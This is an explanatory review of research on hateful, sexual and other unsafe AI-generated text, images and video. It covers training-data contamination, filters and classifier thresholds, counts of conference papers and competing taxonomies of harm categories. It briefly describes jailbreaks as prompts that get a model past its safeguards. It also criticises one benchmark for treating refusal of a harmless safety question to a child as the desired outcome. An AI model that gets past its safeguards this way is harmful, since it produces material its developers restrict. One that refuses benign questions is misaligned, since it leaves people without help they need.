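# Research on Hateful, Sexually Explicit and Other Unsafe Text, Images and Video Made by AI

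## What is harmful content, and how does a generator come to produce it?

In AI research, harmful content means output that a policy restricts because of what it says or shows, such as hateful or sexually explicit text, pictures of gore, or encouragement to self-harm. Language models, image generators and video generators can all produce it. Content safety is the part of AI safety concerned with how often such output appears and how to prevent it. There is no fixed list of harmful content. A realistic picture of a wound may suit a surgical textbook but not a children's app. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) call the choice of what to filter "a normative governance decision".

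Content safety is part of responsible AI. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes responsible AI as an umbrella term for research and practice aimed at safe, reliable and ethical AI systems. Responsible AI also covers fairness (whether a system is biased against some groups), accountability (who is responsible for its mistakes) and transparency (whether anyone can understand its decisions).

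Researchers use the word "safety" for at least three things, which *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) separates. Content safety covers hateful, sexually explicit, self-harm-related and similar material. Adversarial safety concerns whether a user can induce a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, usually with a specially written prompt known as a jailbreak. Agentic safety concerns whether someone can lead a model that acts through tools into fraud or into leaking private data. Content safety and adversarial safety overlap, since people often use jailbreaks to get the same hateful or sexual text, but a model that handles plain requests well can still do badly against a determined user.

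Confusing these meanings causes practical problems. Onuoha and colleagues audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They found a careful Swahili test, reviewed by native speakers, that covered only fraud and data leaks by agents. A developer who took it as proof that a model was safe in Swahili would have learned nothing about how the model handled hate speech or self-harm in that language.

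The field grew out of the moderation of social media posts. Kelley and colleagues recount that platforms used to act after harmful content had appeared, by removing what users had flagged or answering legal requests. To detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), platforms match uploads to hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known pictures. This worked because a limited stock of images kept circulating. Abusive language varies too much for fingerprints, so platforms rely on user reports and on classifiers such as Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Both hashes and classifiers work less well on generated content. Hashes recognise only copies, so they miss the new pictures a generator makes. Some of the older definitions of toxicity also fit generated text poorly. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, lists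 one from 2017 that defines toxic remarks as those that drive people away from a conversation. This definition suits a comment thread better than a private exchange with a chatbot.

### How the generators work

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that computing the probabilities and drawing from them are separate operations, and that most accounts skip the second. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly end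 with "right", "around" or "back". The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and a tester who collects only one reply to each prompt may miss a harmful one that appears occasionally.

The probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the procedure with "Mary had a little lamb". Given only "Mary", the model produces probabilities for the next word. The training software compares them with the word that actually follows, "had", and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that "had" becomes more likely. It then repeats the process with "Mary had", and continues through the whole collection.

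That procedure does not distinguish decent text from vile text. Aboulalaâ remarks, about grammar, that high probability means text is typical, not that it is correct. The same reasoning applies to abuse, since the typical continuation of a half-finished insult is the rest of the insult. A model with no further training will mirror the web, in CSET's words, "hate speech, dangerous information, and all".

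In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 3 million pages from three common web datasets. They estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic, depending on the dataset. Another 3.4% to 10.6% covered the same subjects without promoting harm, as in a news report on a riot or a page on suicide prevention. The toxic share is small, but these datasets contain trillions of tokens, so the total amount of toxic text is large.

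Most recent image generators are diffusion models. In training, the software adds random noise to a captioned picture step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little at each step, guided by the user's prompt. Chalkdust's *What a load of noise*, a mathematical guide for beginners, describes this as gradually refining randomness into a meaningful image.

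Besides diffusion, *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) covers flow matching, which learns a route from noise to picture that takes fewer steps, and autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. OpenAI says the image generator in its GPT-4o model is autoregressive, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*. All of these systems learn from example pictures and their captions, and large collections of pictures from the web include violence, pornography and hate imagery.

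Until recently, nobody had tested under controlled conditions whether unsafe images in the training data cause unsafe images in the output. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same flow-matching generator several times on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to draw out unsafe images, and used a classifier to label the results. The unsafe share of the output rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. The share of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to an unsafe output rate of 20.6% when spread among 8 million images and 26.2% when spread among 1 million.

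The 16.6% figure is surprising. Even when the team discarded every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. They attribute the remaining unsafe output to the generator's ability to combine what it has learned, which lets it make harmful pictures from harmless elements. The exact percentages depend on the definition of "unsafe", which here covers weapons and disasters as well as nudity and gore. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because their order was the same under all four classifiers.

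### Requested, unrequested and altered

A generator may produce harmful content because a user asks for it, either openly or with a prompt designed to get past the safeguards. Hao and colleagues call this intentional generation and distinguish it from accidental generation, in which a neutral prompt yields something harmful that nobody requested. For example, a generator that returns mostly sexual pictures for prompts containing the word "lesbian" would do so even when the user wanted nothing sexual. Hao and colleagues discuss this example separately, as a problem of stereotyping. Mendu and colleagues describe a similar problem in text, where prompts about the efficacy of vaccines can bring out misinformation.

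Harmless prompts can produce unsafe images far less often than adversarial ones. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, harmless prompts did so about 1% of the time, however contaminated the training data was. The adversarial prompts must therefore account for nearly all the rest, at roughly 18% for the cleanest version and 29% for the most contaminated one. Because the rate depends on the prompts, a claim that a model is unsafe "20% of the time" is not very informative unless it specifies them. Hao and colleagues define a model's safe rate for a specified set of prompts, as 1 minus the share of harmful images among all images generated.

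In a third route, a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks the system to undress them or place them in a sexual scene. The result is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent. This wrongs a particular person, but the wrong may not be visible in the image, because a nude of an invented person and a nude of a classmate can look equally realistic. A filter that examines only the finished image therefore cannot detect whether anyone consented. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such misuse of AI is well documented, but systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

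### Where developers can intervene

A developer can act on the training data, the model, the prompt or the output. Data filtering comes first. OpenAI says it removes hate speech and adult content, among other things, before training its language models. Developers change the model itself mostly by training it further. In one common method, people compare or rate outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, which is how a chatbot learns to refuse. An input filter checks the prompt and blocks a bad request before generation starts, while an output filter checks the finished text or picture and withholds it if necessary. Hao and colleagues point out that filters are quick to add and change, whereas new data and retraining take time and money.

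Commercial products combine these measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes filtered training data, a language model that checks each request and can refuse it, and a separate monitor that inspects the text and any uploaded photo together for signs of a malicious edit. The monitor also inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. Video requires more checks, and OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card lists classifiers for prompts, frames and audio transcripts.

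The Images 2.5 card also shows, as few sources do, how much a system's safety depends on its filters. OpenAI ran the whole system on prompts designed to break its rules. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it tested, 77.0% of prompts produced a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% put an unsafe picture in front of the user. For hate, 87.7% of prompts produced a harmless picture. For sexual content, only 10.4% did, and the filters blocked 89.1%. Without the filters, far more of the sexual prompts would presumably have produced unsafe pictures.

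These prompts are far harsher than ordinary traffic, so the 1.09% doesn't estimate how often failures occur in everyday use. But OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, The Next Web reported in September 2026. At that volume, even one failure per 100,000 images would mean more than 30,000 failures a week.

Filters on prompts and outputs also work only where the developer runs the system. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a user can leave the filters out, and only the measures built into the data and the model remain. Further training can weaken even those measures. When Friedrich and colleagues further trained their cleanest generator on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

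### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Nearly all of these measures depend on a safety classifier, a model that labels a prompt, text, image or video as safe or unsafe. Many classifiers give a score, commonly from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the threshold score at which the system treats an item as harmful.

Suppose a classifier scores 100 images, 10 of which really are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 12 images, and 8 of those are harmful. The other 4 are false positives, harmless images that the filter blocks. The 2 harmful images that slip through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

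| Threshold | Flagged | Truly harmful among them | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 33% | 100% |

Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common harmful items are. If the same classifier, with the threshold still at 0.5, is run on 10,000 images that include the same 10 harmful ones, it still catches 8. But if it flags harmless images at the same rate as before, 4 in 90, it also flags 444 of those, and precision drops below 2%. Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful material than real traffic does, so precision measured on a test set can greatly overstate a filter's precision in real use.

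In a test by Mendu and colleagues, two experts labelled 491 web pages, and the team ran Perspective API over them in 500-character pieces. They kept each page's highest score and set the threshold at 0.4. Precision was 0.80 and recall 0.51, so a fifth of the flagged pages were not toxic, and the tool missed about half of the toxic ones. Perspective's developers built it mainly for hate and sexual content, but the pages also included disinformation and illegal activity, which explains some of the misses. The team's own classifier, trained on all of these categories, reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on a different, larger test set. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged reported hateful or violent incidents without endorsing them.

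## How much responsible AI research is about harmful content, and why?

No recent large count of AI research has a single category for harmful content. According to these counts, safety and responsible AI, broadly defined, made up between 8% and 12% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025. This research often covers hate speech, usually together with bias, but covers violent and sexual content much less.

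### Three counts of conference papers

AI researchers publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences, so conference papers are a convenient sample of the field. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts from 2022 to 2025 for keywords. They covered three general machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much of the research on language models appears. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 (9% of the total) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%). The share of papers on generative AI grew much faster, from 15% to about half.

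Chalkidis and Søgaard then ranked the areas of safety research by number of papers. The top two were information hazards (mainly false or misleading output) and discrimination with hate speech. Malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons came third. Violent, sexual and illegal content came fourth, with far fewer papers than the top two.

They also searched the technical reports and system cards of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, this time checking the matches by hand. Developers wrote about discrimination and hate speech from the start, and about violent and sexual content from early on. Discussion of cyberattacks and weapons became more common later. They counted any discussion of a risk, so the search doesn't show whether a developer did anything about it.

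Keyword counts are rough because some of the keywords are also common technical terms in machine learning. The published word list treats "representation" as a sign of fairness research, "explicit" as a sign of sexual content and "risk" as a sign of safety research. Chalkidis and Søgaard say they used narrower terms for the conference papers, but they did not check those matches by hand because there were thousands. They present the results as trends, not precise numbers. Many false matches would make small differences between areas unreliable, but the large gap between hate speech and sexual content could still hold.

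Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified papers with a language model instead of keywords, since "bias" can be a statistical term and "alignment" can mean lining up two images. The model used titles and abstracts to assign 69,290 papers, accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was a side note. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 6.0%. As a check, a different language model repeated both steps on a sample. The two models' results matched for 98% of papers in the first pass and 85% in the second.

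Silva's 6.4% is about half of Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12%, mainly because the two studies define safety differently. Silva limited safety to work on highly capable systems that might escape control, pursue the wrong goals or help someone cause a catastrophe, and put most work on fairness under ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted fairness as safety, along with toxicity and factual accuracy. Adding Silva's safety and ethics papers for 2025 gives 12.4%, close to their 12%. The match is partly coincidental, because Silva's ethics papers include nearly a thousand on privacy, which Chalkidis and Søgaard did not list as a topic.

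Silva also compared the model's labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition of safety. The model's labels matched 81% of their ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. It classified most of the other papers they had labeled as safety under reliability or general machine learning.

The third count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University. Stanford HAI used keywords to identify responsible AI papers at six conferences and found 1,521 in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462, transparency and explainability with 405, and privacy with 248. Some papers fall under more than one topic. This count doesn't treat harmful content as a separate topic either.

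These counts show different trends in responsible AI's share of AI research. At the four general conferences in the AI Index, the share was about 8% in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes it as flat since 2019. In Silva's data, the combined share of safety and ethics more than doubled, from about 5% in 2020 to 12% in 2025. The AI Index keywords probably miss many relevant papers, since they matched only 67% of papers at FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency.

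### Where research on harmful content gets filed

Silva classifies research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats the bias as a safety problem, for example by testing guardrails. A paper on racist stereotypes in a chatbot's stories would therefore normally count as ethics, while one on tricking the chatbot into racist abuse would count as safety. Some research on safety tools also counts as ethics. Silva found papers showing that toxicity filters and hate-speech classifiers harm speakers of African American English, and these papers framed the harm as an ethical problem. The papers Silva classifies as safety therefore leave out much of the research on hate.

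Silva found that only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The share of safety papers that deal with harmful content could be higher than 11%, because the phrase "harmful content" did not count as a mention of harm to people. The result is better evidence of how safety researchers describe their work. They tend to write about what a model does, with words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", and seldom about who gets hurt.

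Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and about 1% include studies of people. Among ethics papers, 69% rely on automated metrics, and about 10% of those also include studies of people. In research on harmful content, the automated metric is often a safety classifier's score, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the results.

Another way to measure attention is to count the risks that people list. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. One of these, "exposure to toxic content", covers hate speech, violence, extremism, pornography and CSAM. Sexual images made to humiliate someone fall under a different subdomain, together with fraud and scams. Chalkidis and Søgaard instead put CSAM under malicious uses. Totals for "toxic content" are therefore not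 comparable across studies.

The repository is a poor guide to how much attention harmful content deserves, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. It is more useful for finding gaps. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that follows a single framework could easily overlook a subdomain.

### What researchers study, and where they publish it

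The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers research on text in more detail. They searched a scholarly index for papers from January 2022 to May 2025 and found 3,347 records. A language model screened the abstracts, and four of the researchers read the 751 papers that remained and kept 372.

More of these studies examine GPT-type models than any other kind. Many also examine Llama and Claude, but few cover Gemini or Chinese models such as Qwen. This gap matters because results for one company's chatbot may not hold for another's.

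Most of the studies deal with overt toxicity, such as slurs, stereotypes and profanity. Many others examine racial or gender bias. Harassment gets less attention, although it is common in real life. It is harder to study, since a campaign of harassment may consist of messages that look harmless individually. The survey is less informative about sexual and violent text, because its search terms are mostly about abusive language.

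Zhang and colleagues grouped the studies by technical method and found that more treat language models as a way to detect or prevent harm (287) than as a source of it (163).

Where a paper appears depends a good deal on its subject. In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 of 2,182 at the three ethics conferences. Research on racial harm has a very different distribution. Silva identified 254 papers with a substantial focus on race:

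| Type of conference | Share of all papers | Papers focused on race | Share of papers focused on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI) | 76.5% | 30 | 12% |
| Language (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL) | 21.1% | 85 | 33% |
| Ethics (FAccT, AIES, EAAMO) | 2.5% | 139 | 55% |

The table's figures on race are only a rough guide to where research on hate appears, because race and hate speech are different subjects. But they suggest that someone who reads only machine-learning papers will see little of the work on who gets hurt. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES deal more with governance, accountability and the participation of affected people.

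None of the three counts includes the main conferences on computer vision or computer security, so they probably miss much of the research on unsafe images and video and many studies of jailbreaks and filters. Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords for generative AI include "language models" and the names of several chatbots, but not "diffusion". The figures in this section therefore describe research on text much better than research on images.

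### Five possible reasons for these priorities

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five reasons why developers and academics concentrate on some risks and neglect others. These reasons are best treated as hypotheses, because they acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception, and because their paper mainly argues that the field overlooks addiction to chatbots and the loss of skills through relying on them.

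One explanation is regulation. Companies that break laws on discrimination or illegal content risk fines or exclusion from a market, so they deal with those risks first. This fits with hate speech appearing early in developers' documents, but Chalkidis and Søgaard did not test whether new laws changed what developers wrote. The law can also limit research in universities. CSAM is illegal to possess in most countries, so researchers can't simply assemble a dataset of it. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that missing datasets keep academics from studying some kinds of harmful content.

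They also point to commercial incentives. Customers want a product they can trust and feel comfortable with, and a chatbot that insults them is hard to sell. This explanation is plausible, but none of the counts measures how much these incentives influence research.

Researchers also focus on harmful text and images because they are tangible. A researcher can point to an example, label it and train a classifier on it. This makes progress relatively easy, which suits academics who need to publish and companies that want quick results. Loss of skills, by contrast, may become visible only over many conversations.

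These two reasons have some independent support. Zhang and colleagues observe that the overt toxicity in most of their studies is easier to label and benchmark than other harms, and the heavy use of automated metrics in Silva's data is also consistent with them. But tangibility cannot explain the ranking of areas. Violent, sexual and illegal content ranked only fourth, even though violent and sexual images are among the most tangible harms. Information hazards ranked among the top areas, although Chalkidis and Søgaard describe them as harder to identify because people dispute the facts and checking takes work.

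The last reason is industry's influence on universities. Companies have more money and computing power, and they hire away academic talent, so academics end up studying the companies' products and problems. The dominance of GPT-type models in the survey is consistent with this, as is Silva's finding that research on attacks, safeguards and alignment training grew as companies released chatbots. But academics may study popular chatbots simply because so many people use them. A proper test would compare researchers with and without industry ties, which none of these studies did.

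### Does harmful content deserve the attention?

The rise in reported AI incidents is weak evidence for prioritizing research on harmful content. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the annual total stayed below 100 until 2022. These totals include every kind of AI failure, and the database relies heavily on English-language news. Some of the increase may come from wider use of AI and closer reporting.

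Scale and severity are better arguments. With billions of images generated a week, even rare failures produce many harmful images. A single sexual image of a real classmate or a child can also do serious damage, even if it isn't part of a trend. It also makes sense to work on problems where research gets results, and Chalkidis and Søgaard, who want more attention for other risks, accept that researchers have made considerable progress in detecting toxicity.

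Other risks receive very little research. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers on threats to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 in 2025. Silva found 28 papers in six years on AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risks. But this doesn't show that harmful content gets too much attention. The largest safety topic in Silva's data was interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 761 papers.

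A more convincing criticism is that researchers give some kinds of harmful content too little attention. Slurs and profanity are easy to label, and they get more research than harassment, which has a specific victim. Violent and sexual content also gets much less research than hate speech and bias, at least at the conferences counted here.

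## Which categories of harm do researchers use?

Some researchers sort harmful content into five categories and others into 44, and categories with the same name often have different definitions. The same image can therefore count as unsafe in one study and safe in another.

### The main lists

For text, one influential list comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 categories of hazard for the nonprofit's chatbot benchmark. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category.

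Meta adapted this list for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier built on a language model. Such classifiers, called guard models, check prompts and responses against a written policy. According to NVIDIA's developer page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta added a category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let some chatbots run programs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full definitions. OpenAI offers developers a moderation classifier with 13 categories. Six are broad topics, and seven are narrower versions of them, such as graphic violence.

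Several lists of harm categories for images are based on an old content policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used all 11 of the policy's categories to label about 10,000 images, some from the web and some AI-generated. The version published in 2025 keeps the same categories. I2P, a set of image prompts released with *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski and colleagues, 2022), uses seven of the 11. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sorted unsafe images into five types.

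In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues instead drew on regulations and the policies of several companies. They divided three domains (toxicity, privacy and fairness) into 12 tasks, and those tasks into 44 categories.

| List | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | Chatbot responses | 12: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, sexual content, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, specialized advice (including elections) |
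| Llama Guard 4 | Prompts and responses, including prompts with images | 14: the same topics as AILuminate, but with elections as a separate category, plus code interpreter abuse |
| OpenAI Moderation | Text and images | 13: harassment (2), hate (2), illicit acts (2), self-harm (3), sexual (2), violence (2) |
| I2P | Prompts for image generators | 7: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity |
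| *Unsafe Diffusion* | AI-generated images | 5: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful, political |
| UnsafeBench | Web and AI-generated images | 11: the seven in I2P, plus deception, political, public and personal health, spam |
| T2ISafety | AI-generated images | 12 tasks: sexual, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity, disturbing; public figures, identity documents, intellectual property; gender, age, race |

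Only hate, violence and sexual content appear in some form in every list. Self-harm is missing from the five types in *Unsafe Diffusion* and from the 12 tasks in T2ISafety.

### Topic, severity and act

The lists are hard to compare partly because they mix the topic of the content, its severity and the act it would support. UnsafeBench, for example, defines its health category by topic. The category covers the treatment and prevention of disease, so a picture of a nurse giving a vaccine could count as unsafe.

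Most of AILuminate's categories depend instead on what a chatbot's response does. It may describe a violent crime, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Ghosh and colleagues also make an exception for fiction, so a bank robber in a story may urge an accomplice to go through with the robbery. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter, and even describing the abuse is a violation.

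The difference between topic and act matters when developers choose a remedy. If erotica is a problem, it is usually because of where it appears or who sees it, so an age limit may be enough. Instructions for a burglary are a problem because a reader could follow them, and an age limit does little to prevent that.

Categories with the same name can also differ in this way. OpenAI's self-harm category includes content that depicts self-harm. Under AILuminate, a response may describe self-harm as long as it does not enable, encourage or endorse it. A novel's account of a suicide could therefore be a violation under OpenAI's definition but not under AILuminate's.

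Few of the lists measure severity. OpenAI has separate categories for threats and for graphic violence, which mark more severe forms of harassment, hate and violence. Its classifier's scores, from 0 to 1, measure confidence that the content belongs in a category, not how severe the content is. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, which indicates fairly high confidence that the image is violent, whether or not the violence is extreme.

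Some guard models have a label between safe and unsafe. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Qwen3Guard, which labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" is for content that is safe under some policies and unsafe under others, so the label reflects disagreement between policies more than how harmful the content is.

MLCommons bases AILuminate's grades, from Poor to Excellent, on how many violating responses a chatbot gives, mostly in comparison with a reference system. These grades don't measure severity either, so a response that encourages vandalism counts as much as one that encourages murder.

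### A medical drawing under four lists

MLCommons wrote AILuminate's definitions for text, and they allow responses to describe sexual organs in a clinical manner. By the same principle, an anatomical drawing of a naked adult would be acceptable. The drawing should also be acceptable under OpenAI's definition, which covers content meant to arouse and excludes sex education.

The drawing is unsafe if an annotator applies UnsafeBench's definitions literally, because "sexual" includes nudity and "health" includes the diagnosis and treatment of disease. Annotators had to choose the predominant category for each unsafe image, so two of them could agree that the drawing was unsafe but choose different categories.

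Descriptions of Llama Guard 4 differ on whether its categories cover the drawing. Meta's documentation prohibits "depictions of nude adults", which would include the drawing. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's page *LLaMA Guard 4* describes the same category as responses that contain erotica, which would not include it.

A historical photograph of a Nazi rally could count as unsafe under two of UnsafeBench's categories, because UnsafeBench gives swastikas as an example of hate and rallies as an example of political content. AILuminate exempts educational and documentary material from its hate category.

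OpenAI's classifier checks for hate only in text. If a developer submitted the photograph without a caption, it would score 0 for hate because the classifier had not checked for it. Llama Guard 4 is not designed to classify an image without text, and Meta does not support its use on AI-generated images.

### Are stereotypes harmful content?

The lists differ on whether to include stereotypes. Llama Guard 4 and UnsafeBench include negative stereotypes under hate. MLCommons leaves bias out of AILuminate v1.0 because the benchmark tests one prompt and one response at a time, while bias may show only over a longer context or repeated interactions.

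Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, also separate stereotypes from other harmful content. They reviewed the literature on image generators and identified 22 types of risk in three groups. The first group, discrimination and exclusion, includes racial, gender and disability bias. The second, harmful misuse, includes sexual and violent images. The third, misinformation and disinformation, includes copying a real person's likeness.

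For each risk, Bird and colleagues also list who might be harmed, including people whom most lists of categories overlook, such as sex workers whose pictures are included in training data without their consent. Their typology is less useful for labelling images because it also covers job losses and political instability, which a classifier can't detect in a picture.

Part of the disagreement arises because "stereotype" has two meanings. It can mean a demeaning image, such as a racist caricature, which an annotator can recognize and label as hateful from a single picture. It can also mean a pattern across many pictures, such as a generator drawing a man every time a user asks for a doctor, even though no single picture is objectionable.

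T2ISafety measures this second kind of stereotype separately. Li and colleagues count how often each group appears in a generator's pictures, and then calculate how far the result is from equal shares. For *n* groups with observed shares *P*, the score is

(log *n* − *H*(*P*)) / log *n*

Here *H*(*P*) is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all groups appear equally often. The score is 0 for equal shares and 1 if only one group appears. If 90 of 100 pictures of doctors show men and 10 show women, the score is about 0.53.

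Equal shares are a debatable target, because T2ISafety uses five racial groups and few countries have populations divided equally among them. A generator that matched a country's real population would still score above 0. Even so, it makes sense to label caricatures as hateful content and report skewed representation separately, because a percentage of unsafe images cannot measure that skew.

### Politics, shock and children

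UnsafeBench's political category covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests. AILuminate has no such category, although it restricts unqualified advice on voting. An ordinary picture of a ballot box harms nobody, though a company may have good reasons to keep its image generator out of election campaigns. T2ISafety's public figures task also covers harmless pictures, and its examples include a prompt for a picture of Michael Jackson singing. These categories make more sense as rules for a particular product than as definitions of harm.

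OpenAI updated the DALL·E policy in January 2024 to make it more specific to each service. Researchers' lists of harm categories that draw on the older version are therefore based on OpenAI's former rules.

Shocking content is harder to judge because disgust depends on the viewer. UnsafeBench defines it as bodily fluids, obscene gestures and other subjects that may shock or disgust. It was the largest category among the unsafe AI-generated images, with 457 of 2,216. Its examples include extreme gore, which plainly belongs in a list of harmful content, but also demonic figures and disturbing art.

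The three UnsafeBench annotators, all authors of the paper, had written definitions but still agreed only moderately about which images were safe. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Content that is fine for adults may not suit children. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) argue that existing lists of harms reflect an adult's point of view. After reading two sets of logs from chatbots used in schools, one of 282 prompts and one of 26,525, they concluded that children are more likely to ask what a vulgar or sexual term means than to request explicit material.

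Their own list has six categories: danger, sexual content, profanities, hateful content, self-harm and substance use. It is stricter than the others. Explaining a slur to a child can count as harmful, and so can detailed information about reproductive health.

These rules would be far too broad for adults, and some are questionable even for children. A child who has been called a slur may need to know what it means. Khoo and colleagues also scored each response as either a refusal or unsafe compliance, which doesn't work well for some of their prompts. One prompt is a question about whether you can recharge a phone in a microwave, and a clear "no" with a reason would protect a child better than a refusal.

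### One standard or many?

Companies have a large influence on what researchers count as harmful. UnsafeBench took its categories from OpenAI, and T2ISafety drew partly on the policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Stability AI and Google. MLCommons chose its categories by consensus in a working group that anyone could join, but most of the group's members were researchers and engineers.

The main argument for a shared standard is that buyers and regulators need to compare products. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons founder Peter Mattson compares AI models to cars and planes, which also undergo industry-standard tests. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues found that developers tested their systems in different ways, which made results hard to compare or reproduce and could leave important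 risks untested. They called for a more standardised approach.

The comparison with cars is limited because people largely agree on what counts as an injury in a crash but disagree about nudity, blasphemy and political satire. Weidinger and colleagues themselves argue that evaluation is never neutral and that context determines whether an output causes harm. They propose evaluating a system's outputs, then how people use them, and then the effects on society. For misinformation, for example, a tester would check whether a system makes false statements, whether users believe them, and whether public trust suffers. Lists of content categories deal almost entirely with outputs.

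Existing tools let policies vary by product. Developers can rewrite Llama Guard's categories, and OpenAI tells developers to use OpenAI's scores as input to their own policies rather than block content automatically. Ghosh and colleagues class sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, which a developer may leave out of an assessment if it poses no problem for the product. They describe the physical and nonphysical hazards, which include hate and self-harm, as a minimum for all models in all regions.

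Forms of abuse also differ between countries, but researchers do not always need different categories to cover them. For its Hindi test, MLCommons had relied on suppliers who used machine translation and had only a lay understanding of Indian culture. It therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to write new prompts within the same categories. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists who knew the local forms of abuse, and produced 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes.

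There is therefore a strong case for a shared standard for measuring unsafe content, but only a weak case for one that determines what to block. Researchers can use common definitions to report how much nudity a generator produces, while developers decide how much each product should allow.

### How the choice of list changes an unsafe rate

The UnsafeBench data show how much the choice of list can matter. Qu and colleagues labelled 4,048 of 10,146 images as unsafe, and about a third of those (1,363) fell under deception, politics, health or spam. I2P has none of these four categories. Counting only the categories in each list gives three different rates for the same images:

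| Categories counted | Unsafe images | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 in UnsafeBench | 4,048 | 40% |
| The seven in I2P | 2,685 | 26% |
| The five in *Unsafe Diffusion*, with "shocking" treated as "disturbing" | 2,330 | 23% |

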